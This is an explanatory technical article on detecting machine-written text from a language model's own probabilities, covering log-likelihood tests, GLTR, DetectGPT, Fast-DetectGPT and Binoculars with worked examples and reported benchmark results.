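# Using a Model to Detect Its Own Outputs

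## How a model's probabilities can reveal its own text

A generative model can help determine whether it produced a given text or image. A language model can compute how probable each word of an existing passage was, and an image model can often regenerate one of its own pictures almost exactly. Detection methods that use these abilities don't need a watermark, which is a pattern that a provider plants in a model's outputs and later finds with a secret key. They also don't need the training on labelled samples of human and machine writing that ordinary classifiers require. For text, they need the model's probabilities, which anyone can compute if the model's weights are public. Closed models vary in whether they provide these probabilities. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) note in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* that OpenAI's chat interface does and Anthropic's does not.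 When the probabilities are unavailable, a detector can estimate them by sampling the model repeatedly at each position, and in most of their tests a thousand samples worked nearly as well as the exact figures.

People use the word "detection" for three different questions. The first is whether any language model, rather than a person, wrote the text, which matters to an instructor who forbids all AI help. The second is whether a particular model wrote it. Radvand and colleagues consider organizations that approve only an in-house system, for which text from a rival's chatbot counts as a "no" just as human text does. The third is whether that model's sampling process, run as claimed, produced exactly this output. Someone who controls a server could let the right model write but steer a few word choices to carry a hidden message. The answer would then be yes to the first two questions and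 no to the third, and only a rerun with the same prompt and random seed could reveal the tampering.

The source model is the one that may have produced the text, and the scoring model is the one whose probabilities the detector uses. They may be the same model. Language models learn from much the same human writing, so text that is probable under one is often probable under another. This overlap makes it easier to detect machine-written text in general, because the scoring model doesn't have to be the source model, but harder to identify text from one particular model.

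### Surprise and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A sampler draws one token, which is added to the context, and the model repeats the computation. Radvand and colleagues use invented numbers to illustrate how much the context matters. After "The sun", the word "also" has a probability of 0.20. After "The sun also", the word "rises" has a probability of 0.88, because the phrase is the title of a Hemingway novel. After "The sun is", "rises" has a probability of 0.001.

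The probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, so detectors add logarithms instead, and the sum is the passage's log-likelihood. The surprise of a single token is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model allows three possible next words:

| Next word | Probability | Rank | Surprise (nats) | Excess surprise (nats) |
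|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | 0.36 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 1.61 | +0.81 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 2.30 | +1.50 |

Entropy is the average surprise of the possible words at this position, weighted by their probabilities: 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.80 nats. Excess surprise is the surprise of the word that occurred minus this entropy (values in the table are rounded after subtraction). Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) call the same comparison the entropy gap in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*. Token rank is a word's place in the model's list, from most to least probable. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprise per token. A text that averages 0.80 nats has a perplexity of 2.2, equivalent to having 2.2 equally likely options at every step.

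When a sampler draws words with exactly the model's probabilities (temperature 1), the average excess surprise is zero. Word A turns up 70% of the time with an excess of −0.45, and the rarer, larger positive values of B and C cancel it out. The average is zero for any set of probabilities because entropy is defined as the average surprise of a draw from them. A single text's average will differ somewhat from zero, but the difference shrinks as the text gets longer. Radvand and colleagues prove that the chance of a deviation of any given size falls exponentially with length, even though each token depends on all the earlier ones.

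Most systems do not sample at temperature 1. To sample at temperature T, a system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025, *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*). At T = 0.5, the probabilities in the example become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The sampler now picks the most likely word more often than it would under the model's original probabilities. The average surprise, still measured with those original probabilities, drops to 0.49 nats, about 0.3 below the entropy. Discarding improbable tokens also lowers the average surprise.

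A person does not draw words from the model's list. Someone who used A, B and C equally often would average 1.42 nats, an excess of 0.62, but real writers are far closer to the model than that. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that text reads as natural when the surprise of each word is close to the entropy at that point, and bases a sampling method on this hypothesis. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) scores a text by reversing the sign of its excess surprise and dividing by the expected standard deviation. Human passages scored near 0 and machine passages near 3. Human text therefore tends to have higher excess surprise than machine text, mostly because the excess for machine text is below zero. Because of the zero-average rule, a gap this large cannot arise when a detector scores plain temperature-1 text with the same model in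 the same context. The gap requires a sharpened sampler or a scoring model that differs from the source.

An average of zero does not prove authorship either. A writer who used word A 77% of the time and word C 23% of the time, and never used word B, would also average almost exactly zero, despite having habits quite unlike the model's. The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because it holds only in the context the model had when it wrote, and a detector seldom has the prompt.

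Raw surprise, without the entropy subtracted, can help reveal a model's own text even at temperature 1, where excess surprise gives no signal. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct token by token and found a median of 0.02 nats on the model's own chat answers and 1.74 on web text without chat formatting. A model as certain of its next token as Llama was in its own answers writes text with low raw surprise.

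### The best possible test, and why nobody can run it

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, known since 1933, gives the best test for distinguishing two fully specified sources. Among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that catches the most true cases sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio (restated in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing*, 2019). For text, this ratio is the passage's probability under the model divided by its probability under the distribution of human writing (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, 2025).

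The denominator matters because some human text is highly predictable. The opening of a standard software licence is very probable under any large model, but people also reproduce it all the time, so its ratio is not unusually high. A detector that used only the numerator would flag it. Koike and colleagues prove that, for an idealized model trained to its limit, the same ratio is also the best statistic for deciding whether a text was in the model's training data. As a result, a passage the model memorized can resemble one it wrote.

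The denominator, the probability that a person would write a given text, is unknown, so each method uses a substitute. Koike and colleagues sort the substitutes into two main families. Methods in the first use an outside reference, such as a second language model. Methods in the second average the model's own probabilities over altered versions of the passage, which is the idea behind DetectGPT's probability curvature. The simplest detectors, which only put a threshold on log-likelihood, in effect treat the denominator as the same for every text of a given length.

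If a detector had the exact probability distributions of both human and machine text, its accuracy would improve greatly with the length of the text. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) treats tokens as independent, which makes the problem easier, and finds that the share of machine texts a test misses falls roughly as e^(−nD), where n is the number of tokens and D is the divergence between human and machine text in nats per token. If D were 0.05, the exponential factor would be about 1/150 at 100 tokens and 1/22,000 at 200. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) concludes that detection is possible however close the two distributions are, given enough samples, but this result applies to an ideal detector. A real detector has only a poor substitute for the human distribution, so it can keep making the same mistake however long the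 text is.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means that the detector separates the texts well but gives the higher scores to human text. Dubois and colleagues found that the AUROC of Binoculars, a detector that compares two models' probabilities, fell from 0.99 on text generated at temperature 0.5 to 0.02 at temperature 1.1.

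AUROC averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, but anyone who uses the detector has to pick one. A detector that catches nothing until it is allowed to flag 5% of human texts, and everything beyond that point, has an AUROC of 0.95 but would miss everything at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) argues that where an accusation of cheating may follow, controlling false positives matters more than a balanced trade-off, and it sets its threshold on a separate sample of human texts. Bao and colleagues report an AUROC only slightly higher for ChatGPT's stories (0.99) than for GPT-4's (0.96), but at a false-positive rate of 10% they caught 98% of ChatGPT's and 89% of GPT-4's. At 1%, they still caught 87% of ChatGPT's.

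A false-positive rate also depends as much on whose writing is tested as on the detector. Radvand and colleagues cite a finding that trained classifiers flagged 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Bao and colleagues warn that detectors built on language models may share this bias.

The chance that a flagged text is machine-made depends on the base rate, the share of machine text among everything the detector reads, so even an accurate false-positive rate is not enough to determine it. If a detector catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, then among 10,000 texts of which 5% are machine-made, it flags 450 of the 500 machine texts and 95 of the 9,500 human ones. Of these 545 flags, 83% are correct. If only 1% of the texts were machine-made, fewer than half the flags would be correct. Radvand and colleagues quote a much higher base rate from scientific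 publishing, where 36% of the abstracts from 7,177 submitted manuscripts contained at least some AI text. At that rate, 98% of the flags would be correct if the detector did as well on partly machine-written abstracts as on fully machine-written ones, which is doubtful.

### The tests of 2019

The first widely used tests for text from modern language models date from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) credits Solaiman and colleagues with noticing how well a very simple rule worked. The rule flags a passage if its average log-probability per token under the source model exceeds a threshold.

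*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is a visual tool that helps human readers detect machine text. It colours each word by its rank in the scoring model's list of predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for everything else. Machine text is mostly green and yellow, while human text has more red and purple. In a comparison of six sources with 50 articles each, detection based on the rank colours reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for detection based on average probability. Human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did. Thirty-five students judged texts correctly 54% of the time without the colours and 72% of the time with them. The unaided round always came first, so practice may account for part of the gain.

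Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledged their central assumption that systems sample mostly from the most probable tokens. Their GPT-2 texts were sampled at temperature 0.7 or from the 40 most probable tokens. Later work shows how much detection depends on this assumption. In *DetectLLM*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) sampled at temperature 1 and used each source model to score its own text. On news articles, the log-likelihood rule had an AUROC of 0.89 for the largest GPT-2 and 0.57 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the Llama figure was 0.43, worse than guessing.

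Despite this decline, Bao and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.94 on ChatGPT's text by applying the plain log-likelihood rule with a small unrelated model as the scorer. A likely reason is the very low entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured in a chat model. But how well the rule works depends on how people use the model. Tian, Pan and Peng (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables*, compared film synopses from Llama 3 and GPT-4 with human ones. Perplexity separated machine from human synopses with an AUROC of 0.98 at temperature 0.7, and barely at all at temperature 1. When the prompts had the models plan, expand and then revise their drafts, the machine synopses became more surprising than the human ones, so a rule that flags low surprise would have flagged the human synopses instead.

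## DetectGPT: testing whether small rewrites lower a text's probability

The 2019 tests flag a passage when its log-likelihood exceeds a threshold, so they can mistake predictable human text for machine text. In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues proposed DetectGPT, which instead compares the passage's log-likelihood with that of slightly reworded versions. They hypothesized that a model's sample sits near a local peak of that model's log-likelihood, so most small rewordings make it less probable. Human text tends not to sit on a peak, so rewording it may raise or lower its probability. Because the reworded versions cover the same subject, the comparison partly corrects for how predictable that subject is.

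### The procedure

DetectGPT needs a scoring model, ideally the suspected source, and a second model to write the alternatives. For the second job Mitchell and colleagues mostly used the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model that can fill gaps in a text. The procedure has six steps:

1. Blank out randomly chosen two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone.
2. Let T5 fill the gaps, which gives a rewrite with roughly the same meaning.
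3. Repeat until there are about 100 rewrites.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of the original and of every rewrite under the scoring model.
5. Subtract the rewrites' average from the original's value. The result is the perturbation discrepancy.
6. Divide by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-likelihoods, and flag the passage if the result exceeds a threshold.

The perturbation discrepancy of a passage x is

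d(x) = log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)]

where p is the probability under the scoring model, x̃ is a random rewrite and E is the average over rewrites. Suppose a machine-written passage has a log-likelihood of −300 nats and its rewrites average −312, with a standard deviation of 5. The discrepancy is 12, or 2.4 after normalization. A human passage at −340 whose rewrites average −341, with the same spread, gets 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

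Normalization typically added about 0.02 to the AUROC. Accuracy improved with more rewrites up to about 100, then levelled off. A single threshold on the discrepancy roughly separated human text from text generated by GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, across four domains. This is useful for testing a passage without knowing what kind of writing it came from.

### Why the discrepancy resembles curvature

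Mitchell and colleagues interpret the discrepancy as a measure of how sharply the log-likelihood curves downward around the passage. For a smooth function f of many variables, the second derivatives at a point x form a matrix H, the Hessian. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the curvature along every axis and is negative at a peak.

Hutchinson's trace estimator, published in 1990, gives the trace without computing the whole matrix. Draw a random vector z whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

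tr(H) = E[zᵀHz]

The product zᵀHz is a sum of terms zᵢzⱼHᵢⱼ. When i and j differ, zᵢzⱼ averages zero, and when they are the same it averages one, so only the diagonal survives. The quantity zᵀHz is also the second derivative of f in the direction z, which a finite difference approximates:

zᵀHz ≈ [f(x + hz) + f(x − hz) − 2f(x)] / h²

Now set the step size h to 1 and take the average. If z and −z are equally likely, f(x + z) and f(x − z) have the same average, and rearranging gives

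−tr(H)/2 ≈ f(x) − E[f(x + z)]

If f is the log-likelihood, the right-hand side has the same form as the perturbation discrepancy, so a large positive discrepancy would mean a strongly negative trace.

For text, however, this is only an analogy. A passage is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a small vector can't be added to it, and the log-likelihood has no derivatives with respect to the words. Mitchell and colleagues address this by imagining a continuous space of meanings in which T5 takes a small random step and then turns the new point back into words. T5's edits may not be symmetric or have independent components, as the derivation requires, and a step of size 1 may not be small. The evidence for the interpretation is indirect. Larger T5 models, which should represent meaning better, gave better detection, while filling the gaps with random vocabulary gave poor detection.

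The peak also depends on which model writes the alternatives. Suppose the source model filled the gaps, using the exact probabilities it implies for the missing words given the text on both sides. Each rewrite of a temperature-1 sample would then be another sample from the same distribution, and the average discrepancy would be zero. The positive discrepancies on such samples must therefore come from differences between T5's word choices and the source model's. The detector doesn't depend on the curvature interpretation, because it only needs the discrepancy to differ between human and machine text.

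### Results from 2023

Mitchell and colleagues tested five open models, ranging from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. They prompted each model with the first 30 tokens of human texts, sampled continuations at temperature 1, and then used the same model to score the text it had generated. The table gives AUROCs, with 500 texts for each combination of model and domain. The log-rank test averages the logarithms of the token ranks.

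| Type of text | Log-likelihood, five-model average | Log-rank, five-model average | DetectGPT, five-model average | DetectGPT, GPT-NeoX only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Stories | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

DetectGPT's gain over earlier tests was largest on news. On news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT scored 0.95, while log-rank, the best earlier test, scored 0.81. The earlier tests already did well on stories, and log-rank did slightly better than DetectGPT on those generated by GPT-NeoX.

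DetectGPT's score on Wikipedia-style text fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX, and it was lower still for the 13-billion-parameter Llama. Su and colleagues measured 0.47 on Llama's text with 50 rewrites per passage, and Bao and colleagues measured 0.52 with 100. Both scores are close to chance, even though Llama itself computed the probabilities. Model size alone does not explain the decline, because DetectGPT scored 0.91 on Wikipedia-style text from an OPT model of the same size.

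Mitchell and colleagues also compared DetectGPT with classifiers that OpenAI had trained on millions of GPT-2 samples. The classifiers did about as well as DetectGPT on English news. On German news they failed, while DetectGPT's accuracy hardly changed. On text from two models with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 and Jurassic-2, DetectGPT averaged 0.83 and the better classifier averaged 0.82.

In all these tests the detector had access to the source model. To test detection without that access, Mitchell and colleagues tried all nine pairings of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J as source and scoring model, with 200 samples from each of the three domains. Detection was best when a model scored its own text and worse when another model scored it. On average, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scorers than the larger GPT-J.

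Bao and colleagues later measured this drop in AUROC on a larger set of texts. With GPT-Neo as the scorer, DetectGPT's average AUROC on text from the other four of the original five models fell from 0.95 to 0.85. On GPT-2's Wikipedia-style text, it fell from 0.99 to 0.74. The discrepancy depends partly on which model wrote the text, but it can still be high when a different model does the scoring, so a high value doesn't prove that the scoring model wrote the passage. Bao and colleagues suggest scoring a passage with several candidate models and picking the best match, but did not test this.

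### Using ranks instead of probabilities

Su and colleagues also used rewrites, but measured how they changed token ranks. Their NPR score divides the average log-rank of the rewrites by the log-rank of the original. The ratio rises above 1 if rewriting pushes the words further down the model's ranking of likely tokens, and it should rise more for machine text. Across seven source models, NPR's detection performance averaged 0.94 on news, 0.87 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.97 on stories, each one to two points above DetectGPT. On Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, NPR needed only about 10 rewrites to match DetectGPT with about 100.

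Their other score, LRR, uses no rewrites. It divides a passage's total surprise by the sum of its log-ranks. A top-ranked word adds nothing to the denominator, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, but it still adds to the numerator if the model gave it a probability well below 1. The ratio is therefore high for a text that keeps to the model's top-ranked words even where no word has a high probability. On Wikipedia paragraphs LRR averaged 0.89, better than both rewriting methods, which raised the question of whether detection needed rewrites.

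### Fast-DetectGPT

Rewriting is slow because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. If T5 changes the fifth word, the scoring model has to recompute everything from the sixth onward, and it must repeat this for each of the 100 rewrites. Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao and colleagues introduced later in 2023, leaves the passage unchanged. It takes the model's distribution over the next token at every position, given the actual preceding words, and draws alternatives to the token that occurred. The draws at different positions are independent, so a full set of them would seldom make a readable sentence. They only show how probable a typical draw would be at each position. One pass through the model supplies all the distributions, and the detector can draw 10,000 sets of alternatives from them with little extra computation.

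The score is

score(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihoods of the alternatives. Sampling is not even necessary, because both have exact formulas. Let q be the model that supplies the alternatives, p the scoring model, and v a token in the vocabulary. At position j, with the preceding words held fixed,

μⱼ = Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

σⱼ² = Σᵥ q(v) [log p(v)]² − μⱼ²

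Adding the μⱼ over all positions gives μ, and adding the σⱼ² gives σ².

When the same model both samples and scores the tokens, μⱼ is the negative of its entropy at that position. The numerator is then total entropy minus total surprise, which is the negative of the excess surprise described earlier.

In the three-word example from the previous section, the log-probability has a variance of 0.49, so σ is about 7 over 100 such positions. Text sampled at temperature 1 scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 lowers the surprise by 0.32 nats per token, or 32 nats in total, which raises the average score to 4.5. A writer who used the three words equally often would score −8.8 on average.

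Subtracting the entropy helps because some tokens are much more predictable than others, whoever writes them. Bao and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of single tokens in ChatGPT's news articles had a standard deviation of 2.19, which fell to 1.63 after they subtracted the entropy. This subtraction accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, since dividing by σ added only 0.002 to the average AUROC.

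On one graphics processor, DetectGPT took about 22 hours to test the news articles from the five original models. Fast-DetectGPT took under four minutes, a speed-up of about 340 times. It was also more accurate:

| Source of the text | Scoring model | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | The source | 0.955 | 0.989 |
| Five open models | GPT-Neo | 0.874 | 0.968 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-Neo | 0.822 | 0.962 |
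| GPT-4 | GPT-Neo | 0.623 | 0.906 |

In the last three rows, GPT-J supplied Fast-DetectGPT's alternatives. On the five open models, Fast-DetectGPT with these stand-ins did better than DetectGPT with the source model itself. On Llama's Wikipedia-style text, where DetectGPT had performed at about chance level, Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.87 when Llama did the scoring.

### Newer models and hidden prompts

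When a model's probabilities are not public, a detector usually scores its text with another model. The results for Fast-DetectGPT depend heavily on how researchers generated the machine text. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit that runs many detectors on standard collections of texts, reports an AUROC for Fast-DetectGPT of 0.99 on GPT-4o's stories in one collection and 0.83 in another.

One cause of such differences is the instruction a user gives the model. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, continue the same human openings with and without a request, such as to continue the text for about 150 words. The detector never saw the request and used two small Qwen3.5 models in place of OLMo. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.715 without the request to 0.515 with it.

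Wang and colleagues traced the fall to the numerator of the score, the detector's expected surprise minus its observed surprise. With instructions, the observed surprise hardly changed on most datasets, but the expected surprise dropped. On some datasets the stand-in models' next-word predictions had become more certain, and on others the models' predictions had become more similar to each other. Either change shrinks the numerator and moves the scores of machine text toward those of human text. On stories, however, the observed surprise rose because the detector was not given the prompt that explained the plot.

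The same experiments reversed the ranking of methods from 2023. Across five recent open models following instructions, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.59, plain log-likelihood 0.77 and plain entropy 0.81, with low entropy counted as a sign of machine text. This is probably because chat models' text has both low surprise and low entropy, and Fast-DetectGPT subtracts one from the other, which discards much of the difference between human and machine text. For the base models of 2023, the subtraction removed noise because entropy alone was a poor indicator of who had written a text.

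The choice of stand-in model mattered even more than the instruction. On OLMo's text, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC ranged from 0.23 with a Gemma 4 model as the scorer to 0.83 with Falcon-7B, released in 2023. Someone who doesn't know the source has no obvious way to tell in advance which scorer will work.

Access to the source model helped in some cases but not all. Wang and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT without the prompt, using each model to score its own text and its base version to supply the alternatives. The detector reached 0.93 and 0.91 on two OLMo models, 0.73 on a Qwen3.5 model and only 0.47 on Gemma 4 31B.

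Several newer methods try to repair or replace the score. *T-Detect* (2025) changes how Fast-DetectGPT normalizes the score, to allow for extreme values. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) tries to restore the missing prompt. Wang and colleagues propose RelPPR, a score that ignores how surprising the chosen words were. It measures how far each peak in the scoring model's entropy across the tokens rises above the surrounding valleys, then divides the average rise per token by the average entropy. They expected machine text to alternate more sharply between predictable stretches and points where the text could go several ways. RelPPR averaged 0.87 on the instructed text, but only 0.56 on short answers to biomedical questions, where human technical writing had similar peaks.

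Other successors require training examples, giving up DetectGPT's main convenience. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) learns from labelled texts how to transform the log-probabilities before adding them up, with reported improvements of up to 37% over the best earlier method. *FIBER* (2026) keeps the Fast-DetectGPT score as its main signal and combines it with evidence from other detectors.

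Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Scalars*, train a detector called NeuroStat on 500 pairs of human texts and machine-polished versions. NeuroStat uses the scoring model's internal representation of the text and the whole sequence of token log-probabilities, which Fast-DetectGPT reduces to one number. On a benchmark of ordinary machine text, with a scoring model of only half a billion parameters, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.64, Fast-DetectGPT 0.78 and NeuroStat over 0.99. At a false-positive rate of 5%, Fast-DetectGPT caught 43% of the machine texts and DetectGPT caught under 3%, which is below the 5% expected from flagging texts at random.

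Li and colleagues also tested text from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other recent models, again with the small stand-in as scorer. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while NeuroStat's was 0.83. These results are weak evidence about everyday use, because the models had rewritten human texts under 36 kinds of instruction designed to mislead detectors. But the small scorer wasn't the only reason Fast-DetectGPT did poorly, since NeuroStat used the same one and reached 0.80 on GPT-5.4 and 0.81 on Claude Opus 4.6.

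A detector for closed models can also work without probabilities. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) used language models as the classifiers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classified 99.2% of texts correctly on average, while the older Qwen2-72B classified 48.5% correctly. Text from Claude Opus 4.7 was the hardest to classify, and all the detectors together averaged 73% accuracy on it.

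## Binoculars: comparing a text's surprise with what a second model expects

A detector usually has a text but not the prompt behind it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a request for "a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist". GPT-4 answered with a paragraph about a Dr. Capy Cosmos and his research on black holes. Those words are unsurprising given the request, but a scoring model that doesn't have the request assigns them low probabilities. The open model Falcon gave the paragraph an average surprise of 2.20 nats per token, well above the mean for both human and machine text, so a rule that flags low surprise would classify it as human. DetectGPT also classified it as human, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, put the chance of machine authorship at 50%. Other prompts instead lead to text with very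 low surprise, whoever writes it, such as the continuation "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3,".

Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. Their detector, Binoculars, cannot recover the prompt, so it estimates how surprising a language model's own choices would be at the same points in the text and uses that as the baseline.

### The ratio

Binoculars needs two related models that divide text into the same tokens. Hans and colleagues chose Falcon-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of it trained to follow instructions. The score is a ratio of two averages over the L tokens of the text:

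log PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

Here p is the instruct model's probability and q the base model's, both given the text before position i, and v runs over the vocabulary. The numerator is the logarithm of the perplexity, or the text's average surprise under the instruct model. The denominator is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, or the average surprise under the instruct model of tokens drawn from the base model's predictions. A low ratio counts as a sign of machine text.

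In the three-word example from the first section, the instruct model gives words A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the base model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the log cross-perplexity is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.93 nats. A text that uses the words in the instruct model's proportions averages 0.80 nats and scores 0.86. One that uses all three equally often averages 1.42 nats and scores 1.53.

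Two texts scored by Hans and colleagues show why the division helps. Bob Dylan's song "Blowin' in the Wind" has an average surprise of 1.12 nats, about half that of the capybara paragraph, so a detector based on raw perplexity would rate the song as more machine-like. The song's log cross-perplexity is 1.22, so its ratio is 0.92. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. Hans and colleagues set their threshold at 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classifies the song as human-written and the capybara paragraph as machine-written.

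When Fast-DetectGPT uses the same pair of models as Binoculars, it subtracts the two quantities that Binoculars divides, and the two methods tend to succeed and fail together. If one model fills both roles, the denominator in Binoculars becomes that model's entropy. Hans and colleagues found that this simpler version, using Falcon-7B, performed almost as well as the two-model version. Detection improved almost steadily as they trained the second model on instructions. They argue that the method works as long as the two models resemble each other more than either resembles a human writer.

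### Results in 2024

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on news articles, stories and student essays, with machine texts from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, Binoculars detected 95% of the machine-written news, 93% of the stories and 98% of the essays. Raw perplexity under Falcon detected 65%, 86% and 78%. Both methods had AUROCs of at least 0.99, so the ratio was clearly better only at very low false-positive rates.

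These rates are less precise than they look. The news set had 2,500 human articles, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% would be a quarter of an article. The 95% figure therefore means that Binoculars caught 95% of the machine-written articles with no false alarms in the sample, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of around 0.1%.

The detector was built without examples of ChatGPT's writing, and it also worked on text from Llama 2. Asking Llama to write like a pirate raised the share of missed texts by only one percentage point. Outside English, the detector seldom flagged human text but missed much of the machine text in languages such as Urdu. Hans and colleagues attribute these misses to Falcon's weakness in those languages. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) found that the scores of human and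 machine texts barely differed at 32 tokens, and that the gap widened with passage length up to somewhere between 256 and 512 tokens.

Binoculars detected 90% of the GPT-4 answers in an existing collection. In a 2024 test, Hans and colleagues used instructions from the same collection to sample 129 new answers from the March 2024 version of GPT-4. Binoculars missed 58% of these, but only 3% of the answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro.

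### Text from newer models

Results from later tests of Binoculars differ widely. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the original Falcon pair on unedited text from three benchmarks, including *DetectRL-X* (2026), which contains text from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) tested Binoculars on two other benchmarks.

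| Benchmark | Tested by | Log-likelihood, AUROC | Binoculars, AUROC | Binoculars, share caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | Tang and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.46 | 24% |
| DetectRL-X | Tang and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.68 | 9% |
| HART | Tang and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.91 | 86% |
| EvoBench | Jiang and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.73 | 33% |
| RAID | Jiang and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.72 | 37% |

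RAID dates from 2024, so the age of the source models does not explain every low figure. Part of the problem on GEN, which has text from eight models, is that text from some models is more surprising than human text, while text from others is less so. Under Falcon-7B, text from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was nearly always more surprising than human text, with an AUROC of 0.03 for plain log-likelihood. Text from the larger GPT-OSS-120B was usually less surprising, with an AUROC of 0.78, so no single threshold on surprise can work for both.

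Scientific writing gives the worst results. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares four public detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on abstracts from 23 model versions at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best result was from Binoculars, which caught 30% of the abstracts from Llama 4 Maverick. For 18 of the 23 versions, each detector caught less than 10%.

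Binoculars still does well in some settings. Li and colleagues found that, at a false-positive rate of about 1%, it caught 94.5% of news texts from Granite 8B, a small open model. For other combinations of model and type of text, it caught between 44% and almost 100%. *Gen-Review* (2025), a collection of machine-written peer reviews, reports that Binoculars caught all of them. It also flagged some reviews that people had submitted to a conference, but nobody knows whether those reviewers had used a chatbot.

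Newer scoring models don't necessarily make Binoculars more accurate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested it with Falcon-7B and with the newer Qwen2.5-7B. The study dropped the Qwen version, which had an AUROC of 0.70 on English, and kept the Falcon version to help estimate how much of the web is machine-written.

The old Falcon model can detect newer models' text much better than Binoculars does with it, so its probabilities contain evidence that the Binoculars ratio misses. Tang and colleagues score each token twice with Falcon-7B, once given all the preceding text and once given only the previous token. The difference is how much the earlier context raised the token's log-probability. They then subtract the average rise that the model's own predictions imply for that position, add up the results and scale the sum. Context tends to raise log-probabilities by more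 than this average in machine text and by less in human text. The method's AUROC was 0.94 on GEN, 0.92 on DetectRL-X and 0.98 on HART.

### What the ratio leaves uncorrected

Dividing by cross-perplexity helps when an unusual subject makes both scoring models uncertain. Once the text has introduced a capybara who studies black holes, many continuations are possible, so the cross-perplexity rises and the ratio stays low. The division doesn't help where both models confidently predict one word but the text uses another because the prompt called for it. The surprise is then large relative to the baseline, so the ratio is high. A single odd topic causes few such mismatches, but an instruction that shapes every sentence, such as a request for an unusual style, could cause many.

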